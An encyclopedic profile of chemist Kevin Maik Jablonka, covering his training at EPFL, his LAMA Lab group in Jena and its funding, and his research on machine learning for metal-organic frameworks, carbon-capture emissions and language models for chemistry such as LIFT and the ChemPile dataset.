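# Kevin Maik Jablonka: his career and research, from a chemistry PhD at EPFL to a research group in Jena

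## Education, posts, funding and honours

Kevin Maik Jablonka is a chemist who develops machine-learning methods for chemistry and materials science and tests how well AI systems can do chemical work. He earned his doctorate under Berend Smit at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. Since June 2023, he has led a research group at Friedrich Schiller University Jena, in Germany. The group is called LAMA Lab (also written LamaLab), short for Laboratory for AI in Materials Science.

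Jablonka uses data-driven methods because, he writes in his entry on the University of Jena's *Group Members* page, chemists spend a large part of their time repeating failures and gathering experience. He thinks these methods can relieve this "information-bottleneck". In the university's 2023 notice *Multiple PhD and Postdoc Positions*, which advertised for his first staff, he expressed the broader hope that machine learning could open up expert knowledge and intuition to everyone in the field.

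### Basic concepts

A metal-organic framework (MOF) is a porous crystal in which organic linker molecules join metal nodes. Chemists can swap both the nodes and the linkers, so there are far more possible MOFs than anyone could make or simulate one by one. Machine-learning models that predict how a MOF behaves usually cannot use its crystal structure directly, so researchers convert the material into numbers called descriptors or features, such as the width of its pores, which they compute from its structure or composition. The summary of Jablonka's thesis in EPFL's *Dimitris N. Chorafas Foundation Award* announcement calls this conversion "featurization" and treats it as a separate difficulty from the shortage of suitable data and of shared software.

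A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text and can answer questions or do other tasks. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on a small set of examples of one task, such as materials paired with their measured properties. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models with each other or with people.

### Education

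Jablonka took his bachelor's degree in chemistry at the Technical University of Munich and moved to EPFL for his master's. He also studied computing at EPFL. Jablonka, in *Bio*, mentions an extended study degree in applied machine learning, while CAS's *Kevin Maik Jablonka* profile lists a minor in data science. He had done laboratory work in Munich, but turned to computational work at EPFL.

He stayed in Lausanne for his doctorate in Smit's group, which belonged to NCCR MARVEL, a Swiss national research centre for computational materials science. According to the centre's *Kevin Maik Jablonka* entry, he took part in two of its successive programmes before leaving for Jena. His thesis, *Toward data-driven materials design: From atoms to pilot plants* (2023), is largely about tools and data for predicting the properties of porous materials. While still in Lausanne, he also contributed to an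 open-source electronic lab notebook and began co-leading ChemNLP, an open project on language models for chemistry.

### The post in Jena

Jablonka started in Jena in mid-June 2023. His post involves several institutions, so his listed affiliation varies between publications.

The group's academic host is the university's Institute of Organic Chemistry and Macromolecular Chemistry. Its second host is the Helmholtz Institute for Polymers in Energy Applications (HIPOLE Jena), which the university runs with Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin, a large public research centre for energy materials. HIPOLE grew out of a joint laboratory that the two partners started in 2020, according to Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin's *Helmholtz Institute for Polymers in Energy Applications (HIPOLE Jena)*. Rötger and Burchardt (2023), in *New institute coming to Jena*, give HIPOLE's formal founding date as 1 July 2023, about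 two weeks after Jablonka arrived.

HIPOLE researches polymers, long-chain molecules such as those in plastics, for use in batteries and perovskite solar cells. Its founders wanted to speed up the development of these materials with high-throughput experiments and artificial intelligence, and Jablonka's group does part of the AI work. Rötger and Burchardt report that the institute receives up to €5.5 million a year, 90 per cent from the federal research ministry and the rest from the state of Thuringia, which is also providing more than €10 million for the start-up phase to 2028. This money is for the whole institute, and the core funding for Jablonka's group comes from elsewhere.

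The group also has a grant from the Carl Zeiss Foundation, a private German science funder, for a junior research group called "Polymers in Energy Applications". This is the official title on the University of Jena's page for the group, but its members call it LAMA Lab. The group's papers list its members under different institutions. A 2025 paper on a chemistry dataset by Mirza, Alampara and colleagues gives four Jena affiliations for Jablonka: the university, HIPOLE, the Center for Energy and Environmental Chemistry and the Jena Center for Soft Matter. Adrian Mirza, a doctoral student in the group, is listed under HIPOLE and Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin, and his colleagues Nawaf Alampara and Martiño Ríos-García under the university.

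The University of Jena describes Jablonka's rank in different ways. His group's own page calls him an "independent research group leader". *LAMA Lab Honored with “Best Research Environment 2024” Award* describes him as "a junior research group leader in the Schubert Group", led by Ulrich Schubert, who holds the chair of Organic Chemistry II and was HIPOLE's founding director. The *Group Members* page for Schubert's group lists Jablonka among the group leaders of the Jena Center for Soft Matter, with a research group under his own name. The centre's profile, *Dr. Kevin M. Jablonka*, gives his function as *Nachwuchsgruppenleiter*, German for junior group leader.

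These descriptions are compatible, since "independent" describes the research and "junior" the rank. In Germany a junior group leader typically has a fixed-term grant, hires staff and sets a research programme without holding a professorship, and often belongs administratively to a professor's department. In late 2026 Jablonka was still a junior research group leader and not a professor. The University of Jena's *Newly appointed professors 2026* does not include him, and Körner calls him "Dr Kevin Jablonka" in a university news report from the same year, *Artificial intelligence evaluates chemical spectra in minutes*.

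### Funding

The group depends on a grant from the Carl Zeiss Foundation, which lists a budget of €2.14 million for June 2023 to May 2029. The foundation's description of the grant's purpose deals only with polymers. Researchers often find new polymers by chance or through slow experiments, and Jablonka is to design them systematically instead, using machine learning, new data sets and new digital representations. Experimental partners are to check his predictions, with materials for energy storage as the main target.

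The group has used the money more broadly than that. In the 2023 recruitment notice, polymers were the application, but the three research lines were general. The first was new "inductive biases", the assumptions built into a model that steer what it learns when data are scarce; Jablonka proposed to take some of these from language models. The second was active learning with a human in the loop, where an algorithm suggests the next experiment and a chemist has a say in it. The third was new ways of training models. By 2026 the foundation was acknowledged in work with no particular tie to polymers, including the group's paper *Beyond Learning on Molecules by Weakly Supervising on Molecules* (2026) and the system for interpreting chemical spectra that Körner reported on. Such drift is ordinary for a six-year grant to a young investigator, and the notice had announced most of it in advance,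 though a funder that wanted only battery polymers might object.

SOL-AI, which the Helmholtz Association supports, is a collaboration in which Jablonka is one of many participants. It aims to build a foundation model for photovoltaics, a large, broadly trained model that researchers can use for many tasks. According to the Helmholtz Association's *SOL-AI* page, solar-cell research now produces so many publications that researchers struggle to use the latest findings. The model is meant to bring together scattered experimental results and help researchers improve devices and find new solar materials. The project began on 1 May 2024 under Stefan Sandfeld, a materials-data scientist at Forschungszentrum Jülich, according to the centre's *IAS-9 will lead one of four pilot projects*. HI ERN's *Innovation Driver AI* lists the other partners as the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Helmholtz-Zentrum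 Hereon and Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin, which is also HIPOLE's parent. SOL-AI is one of four pilot projects in a Helmholtz programme on foundation models. The Helmholtz Association puts their combined funding at €11 million over three years, with a further €12 million for infrastructure.

Jablonka joined FAIRmat as a principal investigator in November 2023. The consortium handles research data in condensed-matter physics and the chemical physics of solids, and is part of Germany's national research data infrastructure, funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG). "FAIR" stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The University of Jena's *Kevin joins FAIRmat as leader of the Artificial-intelligence Toolkit* lists him as the leader of Task E7. The toolkit is a free service within NOMAD, a platform for materials data, and helps users sort large data sets, look for trends and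 anomalies, and pick out candidate materials for a given use. The role continues an interest from his doctoral years, when he worked on electronic lab notebooks and on making chemical data machine-readable.

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, recommended €786,060 over two years for a benchmark to test whether language-model agents can solve problems of organic structural analysis, which means identifying a molecule from measurements made on it. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and deciding on the next step. Good Ventures' *Friedrich Schiller University Jena* (2024) dates the award to October 2024. The grant came out of a call for benchmarks of agents on "consequential real-world tasks", and Open Philanthropy files it under its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Unlike the other funders, which pay mainly for tools that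 help chemists, Open Philanthropy is paying to measure what agents can do. Spread evenly, the grant comes to about €393,000 a year, slightly more than the roughly €357,000 a year from the Carl Zeiss Foundation.

A single project can draw on several funding sources. For the spectra system, Körner lists the Carl Zeiss Foundation as the funder, with additional support from SOL-AI, Helmholtz computing resources, Open Philanthropy and FAIRmat. Jablonka has also received a Google Research Scholar Award, acknowledged in *Beyond Learning on Molecules by Weakly Supervising on Molecules*.

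### Honours

In 2022 Jablonka was named one of the Future Leaders of CAS, the chemical-information division of the American Chemical Society. In 2023 he received a Dimitris N. Chorafas Foundation Award, given for exceptional work in engineering, medicine and the natural sciences, for his doctorate. The citation published by EPFL credits him with creating "an ecosystem for machine learning in chemistry and chemical engineering" and using it on "problems beyond our current understanding". He gave a keynote on a similar theme at the 2023 conference of the Federation of European Zeolite Associations, with a title that included the words "science beyond understanding", according to the University of Jena's *News*. The idea is that a model may usefully predict a material's behaviour even where theory cannot yet explain it.

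The other prize went to the group. LAMA Lab was one of ten winning teams in the first round of the "Best Research Environment" award, which the Volkswagen Foundation and Die Junge Akademie, a German academy for early- and mid-career researchers, created to honour good working conditions in science. The university announced the win, and the organisers' press release, Die Junge Akademie's *Best Research Environment 2024* (2025), confirms it. Die Junge Akademie's *LAMA Lab* profile appears in a list of shortlisted teams because the academy's website kept the winners' profiles in its shortlist section, along with those of the teams that did not win.

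According to the press release, the ceremony took place on 7 June 2025. The university wrongly gives the date as 7 June 2024; "2024" is part of the award's name. A jury chose 24 teams from almost 300 applicants on criteria such as clear responsibilities, open communication and tolerance of mistakes. The organisers then drew ten of the 24 by lot and gave each €10,000, so that nobody would read the result as a ranking. The merit therefore lies in reaching the shortlist, as about one in twelve applicants did.

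### The group

The university's undated staff list for LAMA Lab includes six doctoral students, one student assistant or intern and two guests besides Jablonka. Not all members trained as chemists. Mirza studied chemical engineering and biotechnology, Alampara studied physics and then energy, and Ríos-García studied chemistry, followed by theoretical chemistry and computational modelling. Mara Schilling-Wilhelmi earned her chemistry degree in Jena. One of the guests, an industrial chemistry student from India, was writing a master's thesis on using language models to extract polymer data from publications.

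Jablonka has put his group's working rules online. He wrote a private handbook before the group began, found by 2025 that the team had outgrown it, and started a new version in July of that year. In the new version, *LamaLab Group Handbook*, Jablonka (2025) complains that papers and journals multiply while scientific output stagnates, and argues that small teams have driven most historical change. He therefore wants members to lean towards acting without waiting for permission, especially when a decision is easy to reverse, and then to tell the others openly what failed. He expects newcomers to correct any mistakes they find in the handbook.

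## Doctoral research at EPFL: predicting the properties of materials from data

Jablonka's doctoral thesis starts from the problem that there are too many possible materials to test them all. In *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (2020), a survey of machine learning in the field, Jablonka, Ongari and colleagues pointed out that chemists could make millions of MOFs. At the time, researchers had made about ten thousand porous crystals and designed over a hundred thousand more on computers. Simulation could only partly replace laboratory tests, because many of the most interesting properties take too much computation to simulate, and for some nobody knows how to set up a simulation. In the thesis, Jablonka proposes learning the link between a material and its properties from data instead. Chemists already do something similar when they build intuition from experience, which he takes as a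 sign that the approach can work.

He wrote the survey with Daniele Ongari, Seyed Mohamad Moosavi and Smit, all at EPFL. It explains how to choose training data, represent a material in numbers and check a trained model, and covers applications from gas storage to synthesis. The doctoral work mostly uses models that were standard between 2020 and 2023 and can learn from fairly small data sets. Gradient-boosted decision trees, for example, add up the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Only the thesis's last chapter covers fine-tuning large pre-trained models.

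### Recording experiments

A model can only learn from experiments recorded in a usable form. According to EPFL's *Chemical data management*, chemists rarely publish their raw data, so others waste time repeating experiments that have already failed. Research groups also store results in proprietary formats that are sometimes incompatible.

Jablonka, Patiny and Smit (2022), in *Making the collective knowledge of chemistry open and machine actionable*, proposed an open platform to deal with this. It includes an electronic lab notebook that stores experimental records in a structured, searchable form. Software converts each instrument's output into a standard format, so groups with different instruments can run the same analysis and compare their results directly. Jablonka and colleagues want data to be ready for sharing from the start, not tidied up afterwards. They thought most of the necessary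 technology already existed and chemists mainly had to connect and adopt it. That may be the harder part, since a failed experiment is preserved only if the chemist enters it in the notebook.

### Turning a crystal into numbers

By 2023 researchers had used machine learning to predict many properties of MOFs, but their results were hard to compare because they used different data, code and tests. *An Ecosystem for Digital Reticular Chemistry* (Jablonka, Rosen and colleagues, 2023) describes the field as "still more an art than a science". Reticular chemistry is the construction of extended crystals, such as MOFs, from molecular building blocks. Jablonka worked with Smit and two Berkeley researchers, Andrew Rosen and Aditi Krishnapriyan, to build mofdscribe, an open Python package that covers each stage of a machine-learning study.

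The package lets researchers access several existing collections of structures in the same way. Because these collections listed different properties for different materials, the team added new data by simulating how nearly 7,000 materials from the QMOF database take up gases such as carbon dioxide, methane and hydrogen. QMOF already contained electronic properties, so researchers could now study gas uptake and electronic properties in the same material.

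The mofdscribe package has more than 40 methods for turning a structure into descriptors. A good descriptor should not depend on how the atoms are numbered, and a model must receive the same number of inputs for every crystal, however many atoms the crystal has. A common solution is to describe each atom's surroundings and average over all atoms. This works when a property depends mainly on local chemistry, but it captures the size and shape of the pores poorly, so researchers usually add descriptors of the whole crystal. The package can also split a MOF into its nodes and linkers and describe those, for instance by how flexible a linker is.

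Even a small choice, such as which number represents each chemical element, can have a large effect on a model's performance. Many researchers used electronegativity, a measure of how strongly an atom attracts electrons. Jablonka and colleagues instead tried a modified Pettifor scale, which orders the elements so that similar ones are neighbours. In a test on carbon dioxide adsorption that counted how many of the 100 best materials a model found, they saw improvements of over 50 per cent.

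Another method, persistent homology, describes the shape of the pores. The computer grows a sphere around each atom and records the radii at which each channel or void appears and closes. Used alone, the method ignores chemistry, so two MOFs with the same framework but different metals, such as magnesium and nickel, would get the same prediction. Applying the method separately to the metal and organic parts improved predictions by up to 20 per cent.

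### Splitting the data fairly

Researchers test a model on data held back from training, usually chosen at random. With MOFs, this random choice can make a model look better than it is. The same crystal may appear several times in a database, for example because chemists measured it at different temperatures. If one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model can score well by memorising.

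The package finds duplicates by treating a crystal as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines between them, and computing a short code from the graph. Slight differences in atomic position do not change the code. The method is fast, but different graphs can occasionally share a code. It also counts the open and closed forms of a flexible framework as duplicates even though their pores differ, so users can switch the filter off.

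Even without duplicates, databases of hypothetical MOFs contain whole families that differ only in one small chemical group, so Jablonka and colleagues urge researchers to keep each family entirely in either the training set or the test set. Another option, closer to what discovery requires, is to split by date, training on materials reported before a certain year and checking how many of the best later ones the model would have picked. In a case study by Jablonka and colleagues, a model's measured performance depended significantly on the split, so a published accuracy from this period is hard to interpret without knowing how the data were split.

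The package can also check the split between training and test materials by having a second model classify which set each material came from. If that model does no better than chance, the two sets are alike, and a good test score is weak evidence that the first model will work on unfamiliar materials.

Finally, the team set up a public leaderboard with fixed data, splits and scores. Anyone who submits a model must also describe how they tuned it. A leaderboard only makes results comparable if other groups use it. Careful splitting also does not remove every misleading pattern, and MOF models could still rely on shortcuts in 2026.

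### Choosing the next experiment

Once a model works, it can help decide which material to measure next. This approach, called active learning, is harder when a material must meet several requirements. Jablonka, Jothiappan and colleagues (2021) worked on this problem with the chemical company BASF in *Bias free multiobjective active learning for materials design and discovery*. Their example was dispersants, polymers that stop particles such as paint pigments from clumping together. A dispersant has to stick to the particles and make them repel each other, and it also affects the viscosity of the liquid. These requirements can conflict, since a building block that sticks well to the particles may also make the polymers attract one another.

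One material Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good in every property and better in at least one. The materials that no other material dominates form the Pareto front. Take four invented polymers, scored so that higher is better:

| Polymer | Adhesion | Repulsion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

B dominates D because it is better in both properties. Nothing dominates A, B or C, so these three form the front. A common shortcut is to add the properties into one weighted total. With equal weights, A and C score 11 and B scores 10, and no other weights put B first. A search for the highest total would miss B, although B may be the compromise a manufacturer wants. Jablonka and colleagues regard any such ranking as a bias and search for the whole front instead.

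They use a Gaussian process, a model that gives both a prediction and an estimate of its uncertainty. Each property of an untested polymer then has a range from a pessimistic value to an optimistic one. Suppose the chemists have already simulated A and B. The model predicts that D lies between 3.5 and 4.5 in both properties. D is worse than B even at its best, so the algorithm discards it without a simulation. For C, the model predicts adhesion between 1 and 3 and repulsion between 4 and 10. B dominates C at its worst, but at its best C has much higher repulsion and belongs on the front, so the chemists simulate C next.

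From thousands of candidates, the algorithm picks the polymer with the largest relative uncertainty among those that may lie on or near the front. It adds the new result to the training data, which narrows the ranges for similar polymers, and repeats the process until it has accepted or discarded every candidate. It never picks polymers that are clearly poor, even if their exact values are uncertain. Users also set a tolerance. With a larger tolerance, the algorithm finishes sooner but gives a rougher front. The method is a modified version of ε-PAL, an existing algorithm.

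For the test, the team represented each polymer as a chain of four kinds of bead, which allowed more than 53 million sequences. They selected 3,125 of these and simulated them all to find the true front and check the algorithm against it. The algorithm reached the target accuracy after 153 evaluations, while random selection needed 1,421.

Random selection is a fairly weak baseline, though the team defends it as relevant. The "experiments" were simulations of simplified polymers, and the 3,125 candidates were a tiny part of the possible sequences. The team used its trained models to look for better polymers outside the sample and found none, but that search was subject to the models' errors. The saving may not carry over to other materials. *Dataset-Dependent Performance of Active Learning Acquisition Functions for Multi-Objective Materials Optimization* deals with how the performance of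 such methods depends on the data.

### Oxidation states from chemists' collective judgement

The second part of the thesis applies data-driven methods to problems that simulation could not handle. One is determining the oxidation state of the metal in a MOF, the charge the metal would have if the electrons in each bond belonged entirely to one atom. Chemists use oxidation states constantly, as in the name iron(III) oxide. But *Machine learning a non-observable concept* explains that an oxidation state is not a quantum-mechanical observable, so there is no fundamental equation for computing it. Smit says in Papageorgiou (2021), *Machine learning cracks the oxidation states of crystal structures*, that most quantum-chemistry programs need the metal's oxidation state as an input.

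Chemists often estimate it with the bond valence method, which adds up a contribution from each bond to the metal:

V = Σ exp[(R₀ − Rᵢ) / b]

Here Rᵢ is the length of a bond, and R₀ and b are constants fitted to known compounds. Jablonka, Ongari, Moosavi and Smit found this unsatisfactory for MOFs. Smit says this is because the geometry around the metal matters as well as the bond lengths.

The team used the Cambridge Structural Database, a large collection of crystal structures. The chemical names in it include the oxidation states that chemists assigned using bond valence, spectroscopy or intuition. The researchers trained a model to predict these labels from the atoms immediately around each metal. Because the model ignores the rest of the crystal, common errors such as stray solvent molecules in the pores have little effect on it. The preprint, *Using Collective Knowledge to Assign Oxidation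 States* (2020), gives an accuracy above 98 per cent. Where the model's predictions differed from the database, the team found many wrong labels. The final study appeared in *Nature Chemistry* in 2021.

Jablonka compares the model to the "ask the audience" lifeline in *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, with chemists as the audience. Isolated mistakes do little harm because the majority outvotes them, but the model would learn a mistake that most chemists share, and a test on the same kind of labels would not reveal it. The 98 per cent therefore measures agreement with chemists. It also combines easy metals such as zinc, which is almost always +2, with metals such as iron, whose oxidation state varies more.

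The model can make "fully unphysical predictions" for structures unlike the MOFs in the database, according to *Run the oximachine*, the software's PyPI page. The deployed version combines the votes of four models and uses their disagreement to estimate when this might happen. Chemists can upload a crystal structure to Materials Cloud's *oxiMACHINE*, a web tool that reports the model's confidence in each assignment. *MOFChecker*, a later package for finding and correcting errors in MOF structures, uses the model to check whether a structure has the right overall charge.

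### Forecasting emissions from a carbon-capture plant

The other application is in carbon capture. Many capture plants wash exhaust gas with a solution of amines, which bind carbon dioxide. Some of the amine escapes into the air, which can harm the environment and force operators to pay for further gas treatment. In *Machine learning for industrial processes*, Jablonka, Charalambous and colleagues (2023) studied a pilot plant at Niederaussem in Germany that takes part of its gas from a lignite-fired power station. The plant used CESAR1, a mixture of the amines AMP and piperazine.

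Future power stations will have to raise and lower their output as wind and solar power vary. The team imitated this with stress tests based on eight scenarios, and emissions rose well above normal. Researchers could not simulate the cause because they lacked thermodynamic data on the amines and did not fully understand how they escape, and because conventional process models mostly describe a plant in steady operation. The raw measurements were also hard to interpret, because operators had to intervene during most of the tests to keep the plant safe.

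The plant recorded data every minute. The team trained gradient-boosted decision trees to predict future emissions from recent temperatures, flow rates and emissions. At the shortest forecasting horizon, the average error was 2.4 per cent for AMP and 4.3 per cent for piperazine. For forecasts one to two hours ahead, it rose to 9.5 and 21 per cent, and the model predicted the trends but missed short spikes. The test was harsh because it included stress tests unlike anything in the training data. Even so, an operator could probably use the two-hour forecast as an early warning but not as a precise figure for piperazine.

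Forecasting alone does not show what caused a rise in emissions. A proper control experiment would need a second, identical plant running on the same gas. As a substitute, the team trained a model without the variable that the operators had changed, or any variables linked to it, and used it to estimate what would have happened anyway. In one test, they raised the temperature of the solvent entering the absorber from 43 to 52°C. AMP emissions rose, and the researchers would have blamed the temperature change if the model had not predicted a similar rise without it. Piperazine emissions fell clearly below the prediction.

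They then used the model to estimate what emissions would have been if the whole campaign had run at different settings. The model predicted lower AMP emissions with cooler solvent and lower piperazine emissions with warmer solvent. Jablonka and colleagues think AMP mostly evaporates, while piperazine escapes mainly in tiny airborne droplets. If so, a setting that reduces one amine's emissions can increase the other's, and designers who replace a single amine with this mixture have to allow for both.

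This is a useful warning for designers, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's term "causal impact analysis" suggests. The team writes that its model "can only highlight predictive correlations" and calls for further experiments. The baseline is right only if the team removed every variable that the intervention affected, which is difficult to verify without understanding the process. To make predictions for the alternative settings, the team trained the model on all the data from the campaign, so no measurements were left to test those predictions. Testing whether emissions fall would require running the plant at the new settings.

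## Building language models and other AI tools for chemistry

Most of the models in Jablonka's thesis needed descriptors, and choosing good ones took skill and time. In the last chapter, he tried to do without them by giving a general-purpose language model the name of a material and asking about its properties in plain English. He worked with Smit and Philippe Schwaller, an EPFL researcher who had already used language models to predict chemical reactions. They first described the idea in a 2022 workshop paper, written before the release of ChatGPT. With a fourth author, Andres Ortega-Guerrero, they expanded it into *Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024.

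### Turning a table into questions

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and trained mostly on text from the web. Jablonka told Körner (2024) that the model had little information from the chemical literature, so its answers rarely went beyond what Wikipedia covers. The team made up for this with language-interfaced fine-tuning (LIFT), a method from Dinh and colleagues that turns tables of data into sentences.

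Jablonka (2024) used alloys to explain the steps in a talk at the University of New South Wales. The researcher starts with a table that lists each alloy's composition and whether its elements form one uniform phase or several. Each row becomes a question and an answer. For an alloy of equal parts chromium and iron, the question is "What is the phase of Cr0.5Fe0.5?" and the answer is "single-phase". In practice, the answer is coded as 0 or 1, and short markers show where the question and answer end. The researcher fine-tunes GPT-3 on these pairs and then asks the same question about an alloy not in the table. GPT-3 continues the text, and the researcher reads the continuation as a prediction.

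For numerical properties, the researcher must also either sort the values into ranges and ask the model for the range, or round them to two decimal places and let the model write out the digits. The team did not adapt GPT-3's architecture or its training objective for numbers. All the computations for the workshop paper cost about $1,000.

### Results against conventional models

In *Is GPT-3 all you need for machine learning for chemistry?*, Jablonka, Schwaller and Smit (2022) tested the method on polymers, MOFs and photoswitches, which are molecules that change shape when they absorb light of a certain wavelength. They described the photoswitches to GPT-3 either by their systematic chemical names or in SMILES, a notation for a molecule's atoms and bonds as a line of characters. The table compares GPT-3 with a Gaussian process, the type of model Jablonka had used for polymers. The first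 two rows give the share of molecules each model assigned to the correct wavelength range, out of five (the micro-averaged F1 score). The last two give the average error in the predicted wavelength.

| Task and number of training examples | GPT-3 with chemical names | GPT-3 with SMILES | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct range, 10 examples | 64% | 34% | 40% |
| Correct range, 300 examples | no result | 66% | 78% |
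| Average error, 50 examples | 27 nm | 50 nm | 27 nm |
| Average error, 350 examples | no result | 21 nm | 14 nm |

For these molecules, GPT-3 did clearly better than the Gaussian process when given ten examples with chemical names, but slightly worse when given ten with SMILES. With a few hundred examples, the Gaussian process was ahead on both tasks. Despite scoring 64 per cent overall, GPT-3 did poorly on some of the five ranges. When each range counts equally, its score drops to 0.34, against 0.26 for the Gaussian process.

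The researchers suspected that chemical names work well because they consist of meaningful building blocks. To check, they split the photoswitches into chemical fragments and gave GPT-3 lists of these instead. Its predictions were more accurate than with a notation that spells out single atoms. Replacing the chemical symbols with arbitrary numbers made the predictions worse, so GPT-3 was apparently using some of what it had learned about the symbols. The comparison between names and SMILES is not fully reliable, however, because the team could not find names for all the molecules.

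A model trained on web text might also have memorised the answers. In the journal version, the team separately scored GPT-3 on compounds for which a Google search found no exact match. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review from Jablonka's group, concludes that the fine-tuned model could generalise beyond its training data. An exact-match search is a reasonable but incomplete check, since the same compound can appear online in a different notation.

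Smit told Körner that the crucial point was ease of use, which he compared to a literature search. A chemist with forty measurements and no training in machine learning could get a usable model without designing descriptors. A follow-up paper that Jablonka and Smit co-authored, *Assessment of fine-tuned large language models for real-world chemistry and material science* (Van Herck, Gil and colleagues, 2024), applied the approach to practical problems. According to the group's review, all the fine-tuned models in that paper did worse than a random baseline when trained on only 15 examples. Ten examples had been enough for photoswitches, so the number needed depends heavily on the problem.

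### Asking for a molecule

The method also works in reverse, with the desired properties in the question and the molecule as the answer. Chemists call this inverse design. In one of the 2022 examples, the question is which molecule absorbs light at 324 and 442 nanometres in two specified electronic transitions, and the answer is a SMILES string.

After fine-tuning, GPT-3 could propose valid photoswitches and polymers that were not in its training data. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each next piece of text is. At higher temperatures, GPT-3 proposed more new photoswitches, but more of the strings were invalid and the predicted wavelengths tended to be further from those requested. It rarely made such mistakes with polymers.

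Jablonka and colleagues checked the proposals with existing computational tools, so the results show agreement with other models, not with measurements. They left MOFs out of this test because they had no direct way to get a MOF's crystal structure from its name. They also warned that people could misuse the research to develop chemical weapons.

### What replaced GPT-3

The GPT-3 work is now mainly of historical interest. Later models could often make predictions from a few examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, and by 2026 researchers were giving general-purpose models much larger parts of a project.

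In October 2026, the Fritz Haber Institute's *General-Purpose AI Models Accelerate the Search for New Materials* reported that general-purpose models did better than specialised generative models in a search for stable crystals. A language model proposes compositions from a family called elpasolites, and software checks that they are valid and estimates their stability from the energy released when they form. The results go back to the language model, which proposes new compositions until it has found enough stable ones. This method adds a feedback loop to the 2022 version of inverse design.

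Other groups have connected models to laboratories. Molecule.one's page *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the company's own AI system chose a research area, wrote and rated proposals, and ran the experiments in an automated laboratory. With Google's Gemini 4, the company's system devised and validated a new way of making drug-like molecules in 31 days. Jablonka's practice of stating a chemical problem as text has lasted, but fine-tuning on a few dozen rows of data matters much less than it did in 2022.

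### The 2023 hackathon

Jablonka then worked with a much larger group on *14 examples of how LLMs can transform materials science and chemistry* (Jablonka, Ai and colleagues, 2023), which describes prototypes from a virtual hackathon that lasted a day and a half. Its 53 authors include Schwaller and Smit, and the collaboration covered 22 institutions in eight countries.

They begin with the mismatch between how chemists describe their work and what their software accepts. A procedure may depend on whether someone stirred "gently" or "strongly", but most programs require a table with fixed columns, and such details get lost in the conversion. They hoped that language models could work with the original text and connect tools that use different formats. Jablonka's doctoral work on lab notebooks had instead emphasized structured records.

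The prototypes included a lab notebook that users could talk to and a tool that turned written synthesis procedures into structured data. One team worked with 240 recipes for more sustainable concrete and gave a language model a few of them as examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning. At first the language model predicted the concrete's strength less well than a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The team then added rules of thumb in plain English, which conventional models have no easy way to use. One rule was that a high ratio of water to cement reduces strength. The language model then did slightly better than the random forest, explaining 72 per cent of the variation in strength against 67 per cent.

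A team from Berkeley and Madison tested the opposite case, where data are plentiful, by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 117,000 molecules to predict the energy needed to break a molecule into its atoms. Its typical error was about 1 electronvolt, while a specialised model that used the molecules' three-dimensional shapes had an average error of 0.02. GPT-3's error fell to 0.03 when it predicted only the difference between the results of a fast calculation and a slow one, but specialised models reached about 0.005 with the same method. As with the photoswitches, GPT-3 offered little benefit once there were enough data to train a specialised model.

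The paper estimates that the projects would have taken many months without language models. It also describes the results as preliminary and says that the teams mostly did not evaluate their impact. The journal's reviewers assessed the overall case for language models, not the soundness of each project. The paper is good evidence that chemists could build prototypes quickly, but much weaker evidence that the prototypes worked well.

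### ChemNLP and ChemPile

ChemNLP, an open project that Jablonka began co-leading in Lausanne, aimed to build a large chemistry dataset and train language models on it, which was more ambitious than fine-tuning GPT-3. According to ML4MS's *Kevin Jablonka* page, the project had support from OpenBioML, an open research community, and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Volunteers coordinated through a public chat server and contributed on GitHub.

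In May 2025, Jablonka's group and its partners released a dataset of the kind that ChemNLP had set out to build. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025), in *ChemPile*, argue that language models reason poorly about chemistry at least partly because of their training data. Existing chemistry datasets are mostly narrow and often contain only one kind of information. ChemPile has 76.7 billion tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes, in seven parts:

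| Part | Contents | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LIFT | Tables of chemical data turned into sentences | 29.4 billion |
| Code | Chemistry-related program code | 18.0 billion |
| mLIFT | Similar data with images of molecules | 15.0 billion |
| Paper | Articles, preprints and safety data sheets | 14.1 billion |
| Education | Textbooks, lectures and olympiad problems | 130 million |
| Reasoning | Worked solutions from language models and discussions from Stack Exchange | 20 million |
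| Caption | Chemical images with descriptions | 10 million |

The two LIFT parts apply the idea from the GPT-3 work on a very large scale. Chemists wrote sentence templates for each table, and software filled them with data. The same molecule may appear as a chemical name, in SMILES and in other notations, so researchers can compare how well models learn from each. As in the MOF software from Jablonka's doctorate, the recommended splits keep related structures from appearing in both the training and the test data.

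Mirza and colleagues compare ChemPile to the way a person learns chemistry, from textbooks through research papers to solving problems. The proportions are very different, though, with sentences made from tables accounting for 58 per cent of the tokens and the education and reasoning parts together for about 0.2 per cent. Researchers can use each part separately and change the mix, and they would probably need to do so to make it resemble a chemist's education.

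Quality also varies between the parts. Specialists reviewed every part, but they couldn't read millions of papers, so the team used a classifier to pick out the chemistry papers in one large collection. The classifier scored about 0.77 out of 1 on 150 entries the team had labelled by hand, so the selection will include some papers on other subjects and miss some on chemistry.

ChemPile is more than twice the size of the 34-billion-token dataset used to train ChemDFM, the largest chemistry model whose training data the team could compare. ChemDFM's developers did not release that dataset. Mirza and colleagues, again including Schwaller, published the work at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers could test whether data are really what limits chemistry models by training the same model with and without ChemPile.

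### Open code and open models

Anyone can download ChemPile under a permissive licence. The group promises on its University of Jena research page to share code and data in a reusable form, and it dismisses computational work without open code as mere advertising.

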